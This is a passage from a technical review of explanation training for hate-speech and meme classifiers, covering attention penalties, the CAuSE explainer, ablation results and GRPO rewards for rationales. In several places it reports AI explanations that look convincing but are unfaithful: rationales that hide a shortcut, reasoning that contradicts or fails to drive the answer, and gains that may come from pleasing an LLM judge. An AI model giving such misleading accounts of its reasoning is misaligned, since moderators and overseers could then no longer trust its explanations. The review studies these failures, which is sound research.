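Plausibility rose more than fivefold in English, and the label score did not fall. Most of the variation in the label scores is probably noise, since five runs at weight 10 had a standard deviation of 0.010 in English. These results are good evidence against a trade-off between label performance and plausibility over this range of weights.

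Eilertsen and colleagues provide much less evidence about faithfulness. They report comprehensiveness of 0.417 and sufficiency of −0.013 at a penalty weight of 10, but no such scores at weight 0. Instead, they compare these figures with the HateXplain results, where BERT's attention without the penalty scored 0.447 and 0.057. In that comparison, comprehensiveness was slightly worse with the penalty and sufficiency was better. But the two papers' attention without the penalty clearly differed, since its token F1 was 0.497 in HateXplain and only 0.122 in Eilertsen and colleagues' paper.

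A comparison in Portuguese is less favourable to the method. The supervised attention matched human highlights better than LIME did for an ordinary classifier with the same encoder (token F1 of 0.745 against 0.670). But its comprehensiveness was about half as high (0.454 against 0.909), even though the method is meant to provide more faithful explanations. The LIME scores come from another research group, and differences in training or in the number of words removed could explain some of the gap.

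### Explanations from outside the training

A cleaner test is to explain the classifier with a method that the penalty did not act on. Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) did this for Telugu, Hindi and English in *X-MuTeST*. They trained two multilingual encoders, XLM-R and MuRIL, with and without an attention penalty based on human highlights, and explained all the classifiers with LIME.

| Language and encoder | Accuracy | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
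|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, XLM-R | 79.3% → 84.6% | 0.514 → 0.549 | 0.647 → 0.740 | 0.309 → 0.138 |
| Telugu, MuRIL | 86.0% → 87.4% | 0.552 → 0.561 | 0.668 → 0.697 | 0.129 → 0.080 |
| Hindi, XLM-R | 85.4% → 85.9% | 0.307 → 0.313 | 0.665 → 0.701 | 0.730 → 0.531 |
| Hindi, MuRIL | 82.7% → 83.6% | 0.312 → 0.316 | 0.559 → 0.689 | 0.552 → 0.494 |
| English, XLM-R | 82.2% → 83.5% | 0.389 → 0.467 | 0.650 → 0.745 | 0.124 → 0.056 |
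| English, MuRIL | 83.1% → 84.3% | 0.391 → 0.455 | 0.737 → 0.799 | 0.090 → 0.086 |

All four measures improved in all six comparisons. Most of the accuracy gains are about the size of the sampling error, but the consistency is encouraging. This is the best evidence from these experiments that label performance, plausibility and faithfulness can improve together. However, a more confident classifier's predicted probability can fall further when words are removed, so some of the rise in comprehensiveness may come from greater confidence.

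The full X-MuTeST method trains on human highlights for three epochs, then replaces them with words that the classifier's own outputs mark as important. This second target is closer to faithfulness supervision, because it steers attention towards the classifier's evidence instead of an annotator's. However, the printed formula runs the classifier on one, two or three words alone and treats a large difference from the full-text output as a sign of importance. A slur that triggers the label by itself would therefore wrongly get a low score. The code may remove the words from the text instead, which would make more sense.

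The last step merges the classifier's explanation with words chosen by Llama-3.1, a separate language model. In English, the merged explanation reached a token F1 of 0.513, compared with 0.475 for the best explanation without Llama's words. Llama had no part in the classification, so its words can make the explanation more plausible but match the evidence the classifier used only by coincidence.

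*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares four penalties, based on LIME, Integrated Gradients, input × gradient and attention. It uses two datasets, HateXplain and BullySent, the second of which has about 6,400 posts that mix Hindi and English. Each penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals the cross-entropy penalty minus a constant that depends only on the highlights, so the two have the same gradient.

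The penalties left the classifiers' F1 unchanged or raised it by up to two points, from baselines of 0.82 on HateXplain and 0.83 on BullySent. The paper reports no explanation scores for classifiers trained without a penalty, so its results don't show whether the penalties improved plausibility or faithfulness. They do show that more plausible explanations can be less faithful. On BullySent, the input × gradient explanations had the lowest token F1, 0.16, but removing their top words caused the largest fall in confidence, 0.68. The LIME explanations had the highest token F1, 0.45, but a fall of only 0.41. These results differ in both training and explanation method, so either could explain the difference.

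### A frontier between two losses

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, used human highlights without penalising an explanation at all. Their second loss gives the classifier only the highlighted words, $\dot{x}$, and compares the result with random selections of words from the same text. With $g(\cdot)_y$ for the classifier's score for the correct class $y$, and $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_m$ for all the selections including the highlighted one,

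$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \frac{e^{g(\dot{x})_y}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{g(\tilde{x}_j)_y}}.$$

If the highlighted words and two random selections all have the same score, the loss is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. If the highlighted words score 2 points higher than both random selections, the loss falls to about 0.24.

The total loss is $w_1 L_{\text{label}} + w_2 L_{\text{contrast}}$, with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. In the main experiment, an algorithm chose 30 pairs of weights to trace the frontier, the set of classifiers for which neither training loss can fall without the other rising. Resck and colleagues picked one classifier from each frontier and compared it with the classifier trained on labels alone. The table shows the changes on the hateful and normal posts of HateXplain. Plausibility here is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when LIME ranks the words that annotators highlighted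 first. The sign of sufficiency is reversed, so positive changes are improvements in every column.

| Model | Accuracy, points | Plausibility, points | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | −9.35 | +6.96 | +0.13 | −0.10 |

The word-frequency model lost nine points of accuracy and gained seven points of plausibility. The two language models lost less than one point of accuracy. Plausibility rose in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, which included movie reviews and tweets labelled for sentiment, while accuracy fell in four combinations and rose in five. These figures are probably slightly too favourable, because the researchers picked the classifiers by hand after seeing the test results.

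Resck and colleagues argue that a trade-off is unavoidable, because a classifier that already minimises the label loss has to move away from that minimum to match the highlights better. This is usually true of the training losses, but accuracy on new posts need not fall, and in five of their nine cases it did not.

The improvement in sufficiency may not entirely reflect greater faithfulness. The second loss trains the classifier on short fragments of text, which the sufficiency test also uses, so the test inputs are less unusual for this classifier than for one trained on whole posts. Comprehensiveness, which does not have this advantage, fell in six of the nine cases. In a direct comparison on all three HateXplain classes, the contrastive method had slightly higher plausibility than the original attention penalty (73.0 against 72.0) but lower comprehensiveness (0.40 against 0.53) and slightly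 lower accuracy (66.5% against 67.5%).

Making explanations equally plausible for posts about different groups can also lower classification performance. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) trained a model to predict the highlighted words while an adversarial term removed information about the targeted group from its internal vectors. They measured the plausibility of the explanations but not their faithfulness. Increasing the weight of the adversarial term narrowed the gap in plausibility between groups but lowered macro-F1 somewhat, which makes sense because the target of a post often helps determine whether it is hateful.

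### Hiding a shortcut or removing it

Critics object that training a classifier to give human-like explanations can make it look trustworthy even when it is unreliable. Resck and colleagues attribute a version of this objection to a 2021 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, who warned that pursuing plausibility could produce convincing but unfaithful justifications.

Suppose a classifier flags any post that contains the word "Islamic", and its attention shows this. Annotators highlight the insults in the hateful posts, and the penalty moves the attention to those insults. If the label still depends on "Islamic", the classifier will keep flagging harmless posts about Islamic countries, but its explanations of hateful posts will no longer show that the word is the cause.

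Resck and colleagues reply that their training never adjusts the explainer, LIME. It changes how the classifier makes predictions, and LIME's explanations then reflect that change. This is a good defence of their own method, but it is less convincing for an attention penalty, which trains the same attention weights that users see as the explanation.

Some results suggest that attention penalties change more than the attention. In HateXplain, BERT trained with the penalty was better at separating harmful from normal posts that mention a targeted community, scoring 0.807 instead of 0.762 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Eilertsen and colleagues found no such improvement. Their version of this score was 0.717 at a penalty weight of 0 and 0.716 at a weight of 100, although the attention had changed almost completely. In one of their examples, a hateful post compares refugees to rabid foxes.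 The penalty moved attention to the comparison and raised the probability of "hate speech" from 7% to 39%, but the classifier still labelled the post offensive rather than hateful.

Only removal tests can show whether the classifier's evidence changed. The usual tests remove the words that each explanation selected, so a higher score may reflect a different classifier, a different selection of words, or both. Removing the annotators' highlighted words from the same posts would be a more informative way to compare classifiers trained with and without the penalty. If the probability falls further for the classifier trained with the penalty, that classifier depends more on those words. The fall should be about the same for both if only its attention has moved.

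### Whether human highlights are a good standard

Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, argue that human annotations can't serve as a gold standard for explaining toxicity. People understand toxicity in different ways, and marking parts of a text often can't capture their reasons. A sarcastic compliment, for example, may contain no offensive word to highlight.

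They also point out that one good reason is enough to make a text toxic. If a post contains both a slur and a threat, a classifier may rely on either one, so an explanation that names only the slur can be faithful and reasonable. If the annotators highlighted both, an alignment penalty would still push the classifier to attend to the threat too.

Annotators disagree about which words matter. Muscato and colleagues report that agreement on highlights, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.49 on HateXplain and 0.62 on HateBRXplain. Rehman and colleagues reached much higher agreement, with kappa values between 0.81 and 0.85, by giving their annotators further guidance and having them annotate the posts again. This makes the training target more consistent, but the annotators may have learned a shared convention that need not be the only reasonable one.

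The choice of target affects the resulting explanations. Muscato and colleagues trained five versions of Supervised Rational Attention on the Portuguese comments, varying how they combined the highlights and calculated the penalty. Accuracy stayed between 89.6% and 90.9%, while comprehensiveness ranged from 0.142 to 0.454. These were apparently single training runs, but they suggest that models with similar accuracy can produce very different explanations.

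Labels are open to dispute too. Eilertsen and colleagues had their classifier's 597 errors on HateXplain reviewed by two researchers, who judged the original label problematic in 335 cases. Excluding these posts raised macro-F1 from 0.682 to 0.796. The size of this gain means little because the reviewers looked only at posts the classifier had got wrong, and removing errors always raises the score. But if even some of their judgements are right, the penalty sometimes trains a classifier to give good reasons for a problematic label.

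### What this would require for memes

For memes, annotators would have to mark image regions as well as words. HatReD's written reasons don't show where in the image the evidence is, and neither do the labels in the earlier meme datasets that Hee and colleagues reviewed.

To convert marks on a meme into a target, developers must decide how to divide it between text and image, a problem that text alone does not raise. Suppose annotators mark the word "smell" and a skunk that covers 20 image regions. If all 21 marked items get equal shares, the image receives 95% of the target. Developers could give text and image half each, but that split is arbitrary, since the annotation gives no evidence that it is right for a particular meme. The words printed on the picture are also part of the image, so the same evidence may appear twice.

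Even a perfect match with human rationales would not show that the classifier had used the compliment and the skunk in combination. A rule that adds one point for each would match a rationale that gives them equal weight. Annotators would need to record that the meme's meaning depends on the combination, and training would need to test for this, for example with benign confounders that change only the text or only the image.

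None of the text experiments described here tested this on memes. MultiBully-Ex (2024), a collection of cyberbullying memes, may provide suitable data, since it appears to include highlights on both text and images. A useful first experiment would be to train the same meme classifier with and without a penalty based on such highlights, then remove the highlighted words and image regions, separately and together, and compare how far the probability of harm falls in each classifier.

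## Training an explainer for a frozen classifier

Unlike an attention penalty, which changes the classifier, a post-hoc explainer leaves it frozen and so cannot raise or lower label accuracy. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' post-hoc explainer, CAuSE, has three training terms meant to make its explanations faithful, and these terms usually raised the researchers' faithfulness score. In the main test on Hateful Memes, however, few of the explainers followed the classifier's label better than guessing would. That test also does not assess the reason given for the label.

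### From the classifier's vector to a sentence

CAuSE explains classifiers made of an encoder $E$ and a classification head $C_1$. For a meme with text $t$ and image $v$, the explainer receives the encoder's vector $c = E(t, v)$, not the meme itself. A small network, $\psi$, converts $c$ into a starting point for the language model GPT-2, which writes the explanation. A typical explanation is "offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes".

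The finished explainer uses only $\psi$ and GPT-2, but training adds two parts that turn GPT-2's output back into a label. At each position in a text, GPT-2 gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. An aggregator adds up each word's logits over all positions and passes the totals through another network, which produces a vector the same length as $c$. A second head, $C_2$, has the same structure as $C_1$ and turns this vector into label probabilities.

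GPT-2 also needs example explanations. Two of the three datasets, e-SNLI-VE (judging whether an image supports a sentence) and VQA-X (answering questions about images), include explanations written by people. For Hateful Memes, the researchers had GPT-4o write explanations of why memes were offensive. Human raters judged 49% of a sample highly relevant, 33% partially relevant and 18% not relevant. The researchers describe detailed hand-editing only for the test set, where they changed 297 of 596 explanations, so many of the training explanations may have been poor.

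The explainer learns its wording only from memes that the classifier labelled correctly. On the rest, it learns only to reproduce the classifier's label. This avoids pairing a wrong prediction with an argument for the right one, but the explainer is never trained on full explanations of the classifier's errors, the cases a developer would most want explained.

### The four training terms

The training loss is a sum with equal weights:

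$$L = L_{\text{language}} + L_{\text{teacher}} + L_{\text{interchange}} + R_{\text{match}}.$$

The language loss trains GPT-2 to predict each next word of the example explanation. With this loss alone, GPT-2 would be an ordinary explanation generator, except that it starts from the classifier's vector.

The teacher–student loss makes $C_2$ reproduce the classifier's label probabilities. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are equal. In the researchers' toy example, the classifier gives three labels probabilities of 0.10, 0.82 and 0.08, while $C_2$ gives them 0.20, 0.65 and 0.15. The loss is

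$$0.10 \ln\frac{0.10}{0.20} + 0.82 \ln\frac{0.82}{0.65} + 0.08 \ln\frac{0.08}{0.15} \approx 0.071.$$

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues give 0.0307, which is the same quantity in base-10 logarithms.

The matching term $R_{\text{match}}$ penalises differences between the weights of $C_1$ and $C_2$. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

### Swapping values between two memes

An interchange intervention runs a network on one input while replacing some of its internal values with those from another input. If the output changes, the replaced values affected it. Two networks can give the same outputs on ordinary inputs and still respond differently to the same intervention.

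Suppose a head receives two values, A and B, which are both 0.9 for the skunk meme and 0.1 for the version with roses. The original head uses only A and gives a harm probability of $1/(1+e^{-(6A-3)})$. The copy uses the same formula with B in place of A.

| Input | Original head | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Skunk | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Roses | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Roses, with A taken from the skunk meme | 0.92 | 0.08 |

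The teacher–student loss is zero for both memes, even though the copy relies on the wrong value. The interchange loss is the same divergence, calculated after the swap. In the last row it is about 2.0, a large penalty that pushes the copy towards using A. In the researchers' own example, the probabilities after the swap are 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20 for the classifier and 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 for the explainer. The resulting loss is 0.083 in natural logarithms.

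At each training step, CAuSE swaps a random 20% of the neurons in both heads. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues calculate that 111 steps give a 99.999% chance of swapping every one of the 557,440 neurons at least once. But a neuron's effect can depend on which others are swapped with it, and 111 steps cover a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

This kind of training had a different purpose in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). There, the aim was to give a neural network the causal structure of a separate high-level model, such as a small symbolic program that people can read. CAuSE instead matches one neural network to another, so a successful match does not by itself provide anything readable. (The two inputs also have confusing names. In CAuSE, the "base" supplies the values and the "source" receives them, while *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable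 Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses the names the other way round.)

### The counterfactual consistency score

To measure faithfulness, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues check whether the explainer changes its label when the classifier does. For each test meme, they find the nearest test meme that the classifier labels differently. They then search for a change $\nu$ to the first meme's vector that makes the head give the second meme's label:

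$$C_1(c + \nu) = \text{the second meme's label}.$$

The explainer receives $c + \nu$ and produces a label. The counterfactual consistency score, called CCMR, is the F1 between these labels and the classifier's new labels. The test uses $c + \nu$ rather than the second meme's own vector because an explainer that had only learned to imitate the classifier on real memes would score well on the latter.

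The altered vector may not correspond to any possible meme, and GPT-2 sometimes responds with text that names no label. The researchers therefore also report the share of usable generations, $U$, and combine the two numbers in a harmonic mean:

$$\text{composite} = \frac{2 \times \text{CCMR} \times U}{\text{CCMR} + U}.$$

A harmonic mean is low if either number is low. For example, a consistency of 83.0 and only 10.2% usable generations give a composite of 18.2.

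Neither number depends on the reason the explainer gives. An explainer that wrote "offensive because of the typeface" would get full credit if the classifier's new label was "offensive". Javadov and colleagues call this kind of agreement between an explanation and a model's outputs behavioural faithfulness. CCMR changes an internal vector but still compares only labels.

### Results on Hateful Memes

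Bandyopadhyay and colleagues trained explainers for four classifiers, first with the language loss alone, then with the teacher–student loss added, and finally with all four terms. CLIP+MFB processes text and image separately before combining them, while VisualBERT combines them early. FLAVA and Qwen-VL are newer models. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Training terms | Agreement (F1) | Consistency (CCMR) | Usable generations | Composite |
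|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MFB | Language | 99.0 | 83.0 | 10.2 | 18.2 |
| CLIP+MFB | Language, teacher–student | 98.8 | 67.9 | 5.7 | 10.5 |
| CLIP+MFB | All four | 99.3 | 55.4 | 50.1 | 52.7 |
| VisualBERT | Language | 99.5 | 38.2 | 39.6 | 38.9 |
| VisualBERT | Language, teacher–student | 100.0 | 40.1 | 41.4 | 40.7 |
| VisualBERT | All four | 99.4 | 47.9 | 55.6 | 51.5 |
| FLAVA | Language | 99.4 | 36.4 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
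| FLAVA | Language, teacher–student | 96.9 | 35.0 | 64.0 | 45.2 |
| FLAVA | All four | 99.3 | 49.7 | 16.8 | 25.1 |
| Qwen-VL | Language | 68.6 | 38.5 | 99.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen-VL | Language, teacher–student | 61.3 | 48.8 | 99.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen-VL | All four | 70.6 | 49.3 | 100.0 | 66.0 |

The agreement column compares the explainer's label with the classifier's label on unaltered memes, whether or not the classifier is correct, so it doesn't measure label accuracy. Each classifier's accuracy is the same in all three of its rows because no training term can change its weights. The experiment therefore can't show whether greater faithfulness lowers accuracy. It does show that explainers for the same classifier can agree with it almost equally well on unaltered memes and still differ greatly in how they respond to altered vectors.

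An explainer that receives the vector from which the head calculates the label can easily reach high agreement. LLaVA, a vision-language model that the researchers fine-tuned to imitate the classifier from the memes themselves, reached only 72.4. Qwen-VL is a puzzling exception, since the full method reached only 70.6 despite using the vector. Many of its explanations must have argued for a label the classifier had not given.

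For CLIP+MFB, the full four-term method nearly triples the composite score of the language loss alone, but only because usable generations rise from 10.2% to 50.1%. Consistency falls from 83.0 to 55.4, but the two scores cover different memes. The first covers about 102 of the 1,000 test memes, which may have been easier, and the second covers about 501. If we treat F1 as roughly the share of correct labels, the explainer's output matched the classifier's new label for about 85 memes with the language loss alone and about 280 with the full method, which still leaves more than 700 failures.

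On FLAVA, adding the interchange and matching terms to the teacher–student loss raised consistency from 35.0 to 49.7 but cut usable generations from 64.0% to 16.8%, so the composite fell from 45.2 to 25.1. On Qwen-VL, the teacher–student loss accounts for almost all of the gain, and the other two terms add half a point. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so half a point is not evidence that the extra terms help. The teacher–student loss alone changed the composite by −8, +2, +41 and +10 points on the four classifiers, but even the larger differences need repeating, because a single run of each can't separate the effect of the classifier from chance.

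The more serious problem is that many of the consistency scores are close to or below what random guessing would give. With two labels, an explainer that picked one at random would have a consistency of about 50, though the exact figure depends on the mix of labels and the type of F1, which the researchers do not specify. With all four terms, consistency was between 47.9 and 49.7 for three of the four classifiers and 55.4 for the fourth. Several of the other explainers scored between 35 and 39. If the F1 is an average over both labels, an explainer that always named the same label would score about the same.

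The composite has the same weakness. An explainer that always wrote a usable sentence with a random label would score about 67 on the composite, slightly above the best result in the table. Only the CLIP+MFB explainers without the interchange and matching terms have consistency scores far above chance, and those scores cover only the few memes for which the explainers named a label.

The evidence is better on the other two datasets, where guessing works less well. With all four terms, consistency ranged from 67 to 87 on e-SNLI-VE, which has three labels, and from 18 to 46 on VQA-X, which has 3,129 possible answers. Across all three datasets, the full method had the highest composite score in ten of twelve comparisons. One of the competing scores, 42.90 for CLIP+MFB on e-SNLI-VE, should be about 29.0 by the researchers' formula. The added terms may well help an explainer follow its classifier,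 but the meme results are weak support for this.

### The cost in plausibility

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility, because a classifier may rely on evidence that no person would cite. In one of their examples from VQA-X, the classifier answers yes when asked whether a storm is going on. The full method's explanation is "yes because it is black and white". The researchers suggest that the classifier may be using a shortcut, relying on the lack of colour instead of the dark clouds.

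The classifier's answer may depend on the photograph's lack of colour, but the paper did not test this. Giving the classifier a colour version would show whether it does. The explainer could also mention the lack of colour because it has learned to mention whatever is easy to detect in the classifier's vector.

They measured plausibility by BLEU-4, which counts overlapping runs of one to four words between an explanation and the reference. Compared with the language loss alone, the full method lowered BLEU-4 in eleven of twelve comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. On Hateful Memes the losses were modest:

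| Classifier | Language | Language, teacher–student | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MFB | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| VisualBERT | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| FLAVA | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

On VQA-X they were much larger, up to a fall from 0.45 to 0.07 for FLAVA.

Some of this drop probably comes from worse writing. The extra terms train the same language model that writes the explanations, and some published outputs from the full method contain grammatical mistakes and invented content. A lower BLEU score therefore does not mean that an explanation is closer to the classifier's reasons. The two measures can also rise together. For Qwen-VL on Hateful Memes, adding the teacher–student loss raised BLEU-4 from 0.45 to 0.54 and the composite from 55.4 to 65.6.

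The reference texts can also reward an explanation for a label the classifier did not give. In one case, the classifier flagged a harmless meme. The explainer trained with only the language loss wrote "not offensive because not offensive", which contradicts the classifier but resembles the reference, since the researchers had shortened the references for misclassified memes. The explainer trained with the full method wrote that the meme was offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes. This matches the classifier's label, but the reason would fit almost any flagged meme.

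Two annotators rated 150 explanations of Qwen-VL's predictions from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Relatedness is how coherently an explanation justifies the classifier's prediction, whether or not a person would reason that way.

| Dataset | Relatedness, language loss → all four | Fluency, language loss → all four |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 2.10 → 2.23 | 3.13 → 2.90 |
| e-SNLI-VE | 2.87 → 2.70 | 3.09 → 2.91 |
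| VQA-X | 1.90 → 2.53 | 3.05 → 2.55 |

Fluency fell on every dataset. Relatedness rose on two of the three, but the rise on Hateful Memes is very small for a sample of this size, and a score of 2.23 is only a little better than "fair". The annotators saw nothing from inside the classifier, so their ratings can't show whether an explanation gave the classifier's actual reason.

Another evaluation did use evidence about the classifier. LIME identified the words and image regions that most affected each VisualBERT prediction, and a vision-language model then ranked three explanations by how well they reflected the prediction and this evidence. On Hateful Memes, the full method averaged 1.08 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.98 for the language loss alone and 0.93 with the teacher–student loss added. This evaluation comes closer than CCMR to testing the reasons themselves, but the full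 method leads the language loss alone by only 0.10 points, and the result depends on both LIME and the judge being right.

One failure shows why such a test is needed. VisualBERT correctly flagged an antisemitic meme, but CAuSE produced the explanation that the meme promotes negative stereotypes about Muslims. The classifier may have responded to a general sign of religious hatred, with GPT-2 adding the wrong religion. Alternatively, the classifier may have associated the meme with Muslims, in which case the explanation is faithful and reveals a fault in the classifier. The explainer trained on the language loss alone generated the same sentence, so the interchange training made no difference here. Changing the religious references in the meme one at a time would help show which account is correct.

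### What the theorem covers

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee, arguing that if $C_2$ becomes identical to $C_1$, the whole explainer becomes a causal abstraction of the classifier. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* defines causal abstraction so that matching interventions on the two models must have matching effects, for every input and every intervention. If the argument held, one might expect CAuSE's explanations to be faithful by design.

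It depends on a lemma about the three parts between the classifier's vector $c$ and $C_2$, which are $\psi$, GPT-2 and the aggregator. Let $F$ denote these three parts together. According to the lemma, training leads to $F(c) = c$, which means the aggregator recovers the classifier's vector exactly.

The researchers prove this only for an idealised head with two inputs, and the printed proof has a gap. It considers swaps between two identical memes and concludes that equal outputs require $F(c) = c$. But suppose the head's score for the first label is the sum of its two inputs, and its score for the second label is always 0. Then $c = (1, 1)$ and $F(c) = (2, 0)$ both give scores of 2 and 0, so the outputs match although the vectors differ. Swapping single values between different memes would reveal this difference, so the lemma may be repairable for two inputs. Even then, it would not prove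 the result for GPT-2.

Even a complete proof of the theorem would apply to the network that contains the explainer, not to the words alone, which are all a moderator sees. The aggregator receives GPT-2's logits, which hold far more information than the words GPT-2 outputs. For example, GPT-2 might output "stereotypes" with a logit of 12 whether the logit for "skunk" is 3.0 or 3.4. The sentence is the same, but the aggregator's totals differ, and $C_2$ can use the difference.

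The lemma makes this more likely. The proof assumes that different memes have different vectors, so if $F(c) = c$, the aggregator's output must differ for every meme. In one case, CAuSE's entire explanation was "This meme is offensive." That sentence can't encode a vector of hundreds of numbers, so any aggregator that recovered the vector would have to take it from the logits. So the more closely the lemma holds, the less $C_2$ depends on the words being informative.

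The consistency scores don't support the guarantee either. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe reading the explainer's label from GPT-2's text, but their printed algorithm reads it from $C_2$. If the label comes from $C_2$, the theorem implies near-perfect consistency, so scores around 50 mean that the trained explainer is far from an abstraction of the classifier. If the label comes from the text, the theorem implies nothing about consistency.

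One remedy would be to give the aggregator only the chosen words. Training would be harder, because gradients can't pass through the discrete choice of a word. The researchers would also have to remove the label from the text. Otherwise, $C_2$ could rely on the word "offensive" at the start of the sentence and ignore the reason.

A guarantee about the classifier's reasons would require even more. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) requires an analysis based on interchange interventions to specify, among other things, which parts of the network correspond to each variable in the simpler model. CAuSE pairs neurons in one head with neurons in the other, but nothing in the classifier corresponds to a phrase such as "people who are Muslim". The 2024 study of VisualBERT came closer because its researchers could switch off a named concept and measure the effect.

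### Removing explanation terms from other classifiers

CAuSE leaves the classifier frozen, so it cannot show how explanation training affects accuracy. To test this, researchers can remove the explanation term from a classifier's own training, retrain it, and compare its labels and explanations with the original's. If accuracy stayed within about a point but the explanations became much worse, the term would clearly be improving the explanations without the labels depending on it.

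None of five published ablations of multimodal harm classifiers shows this pattern. *BLM-Guard* (2026) trains a moderation model for short video adverts, partly with a reward from a second model that criticises its reasoning. Mei and colleagues reward rationales that leave the model less uncertain about its label. ProKDA, the method in *Learn Before You Judge* (2026), trains a model first on background knowledge about memes and then on labels. *HarmTrace* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to identify the target of a harmful meme and to mark the relevant words and image region. The table shows what happened when each team left out one component.

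| Component removed | Label score | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's reward, video adverts | Strict accuracy 91.4% → 80.1% | Judged consistency 0.845 → 0.781 |
| Reward for decisive rationales | F1 81.1 → 78.4 | Judged reasoning 6.2 → 5.8 |
| Background-knowledge stage | Accuracy 83.5% → 80.4% | Not reported |
| Supervised stage before reinforcement learning, target identification | Accuracy 80.2% → 75.2% | Fully correct records 52.5% → 22.4% |

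The fifth ablation, in *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025), compares training on labels alone with training on both labels and written reasoning. The F1 score was notably lower with labels alone.

In the first two rows, labels and explanations got worse together. For the video adverts, this is partly because the critic also receives the correct labels and gives full marks only if both the reasoning and the conclusion fit the policy, so its reward is partly a reward for correct labels. A model based on GPT-4o measures consistency in much the same way as the critic, so some of the gain in consistency may come from training to score well with that kind of judge.

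Another comparison in the same study is closer to the pattern. Fine-tuning only on answers gave slightly higher strict accuracy than fine-tuning only on reasoning (64.8% versus 61.2%) but much lower consistency (0.412 versus 0.585). However, this compares two different training targets, so it does not isolate the effect of one term.

The ProKDA ablation can't settle the question because it includes no explanation scores for the version without background knowledge, but ratings at other stages are more informative. After the background-knowledge stage alone, the 7-billion-parameter model was 74.7% accurate on Hateful Memes, and human raters gave its explanations 3.51 out of 5 for soundness, a measure of plausibility. After the remaining stages, accuracy had risen nearly nine points to 83.5%, but soundness had risen only slightly, to 3.67.

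HarmTrace has the most uneven losses. Its main measure is the share of harmful memes for which the label, the type of target, the specific target, the words that mention it and the image region are all correct. Without the supervised stage, accuracy fell by five points and this share fell by thirty. The removed stage had trained the model on labels as well as on reasoning and targets, and the five-point loss is well outside the one-point margin, so this is not a clear case of collapse.

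Li and colleagues also tested general-purpose models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had similar label accuracy, at 75.9% and 74.9%, but GPT-5.2 produced fully correct records for only 28.3% of harmful memes, against 48.0% for Gemini. Label accuracy was a poor predictor of record correctness here, as Wang and colleagues found for grounding. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any training term. Some of the gap may also come from GPT-5.2 missing more harmful memes, because a missed meme counts as an incorrect record. Both models had helped draft the annotations that people then corrected, which could favour the model whose drafts they changed least.

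In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, two methods again reached nearly the same accuracy on Hateful Memes, 76.8% for reinforcement learning without a supervised warm-up and 77.0% for supervised training on labels and explanations. Their explanations differed only mildly in similarity to the references, scoring 0.73 and 0.77 on BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of exact words. Both methods trained the explanations in some way, and the researchers never removed only the similarity reward. They state that these scores do not directly measure faithful reasoning.

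The closest match to this pattern comes from an experiment on text by Eilertsen and colleagues. Macro-F1 stayed relatively stable at every weight of the attention penalty from 100 down to 0, while overlap with the words that annotators had highlighted was 0.678 at the highest weight and 0.122 without the penalty. But this overlap measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, and the classifier may have used much the same evidence at every weight.

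## Rewarding the reasoning of models that explain before they decide

An explain-then-detect model writes its rationale before its label, so a reward for correct labels can also change the rationale. On memes, this kind of training has sometimes improved both the labels and the judged quality of the rationales, but the usual measures do not show whether the labels depend on the rationales. Studies of general-purpose models come closer to testing this. They find that rewarding correct answers alone often produces reasoning that contradicts the answer or has little influence on it.

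### How a reward for labels reaches the rationale

Most of these experiments use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same input. For each meme $x$, the model samples $G$ outputs, each made of a rationale $e_g$ and a label $d_g$. In the GRPO baseline that Mei and colleagues trained, an output earns one point for following the required format and one for a correct label. GRPO turns each reward $r_g$ into an advantage by subtracting the group's average reward $\bar r$ and dividing by the standard deviation $s$ of the group's rewards:

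$$A_g = \frac{r_g - \bar r}{s}.$$

It then changes the weights roughly in the direction

$$\sum_{g=1}^{G} A_g\Big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(e_g \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(d_g \mid e_g, x)\Big).$$

The first gradient makes the rationale more or less likely, and the second does the same for the label that follows it. Both have the same multiplier, so GRPO trains the rationale even though the reward never scores it. (The full method also limits the size of each change and penalises moving too far from the starting model.)

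Suppose the annotators labelled the skunk meme harmful, and the model samples four outputs in the correct format.

| Rationale | Label | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skunk turns a compliment about smell into an insult | Harmful | 2 | +0.58 |
| The text contains the word "smell" | Harmful | 2 | +0.58 |
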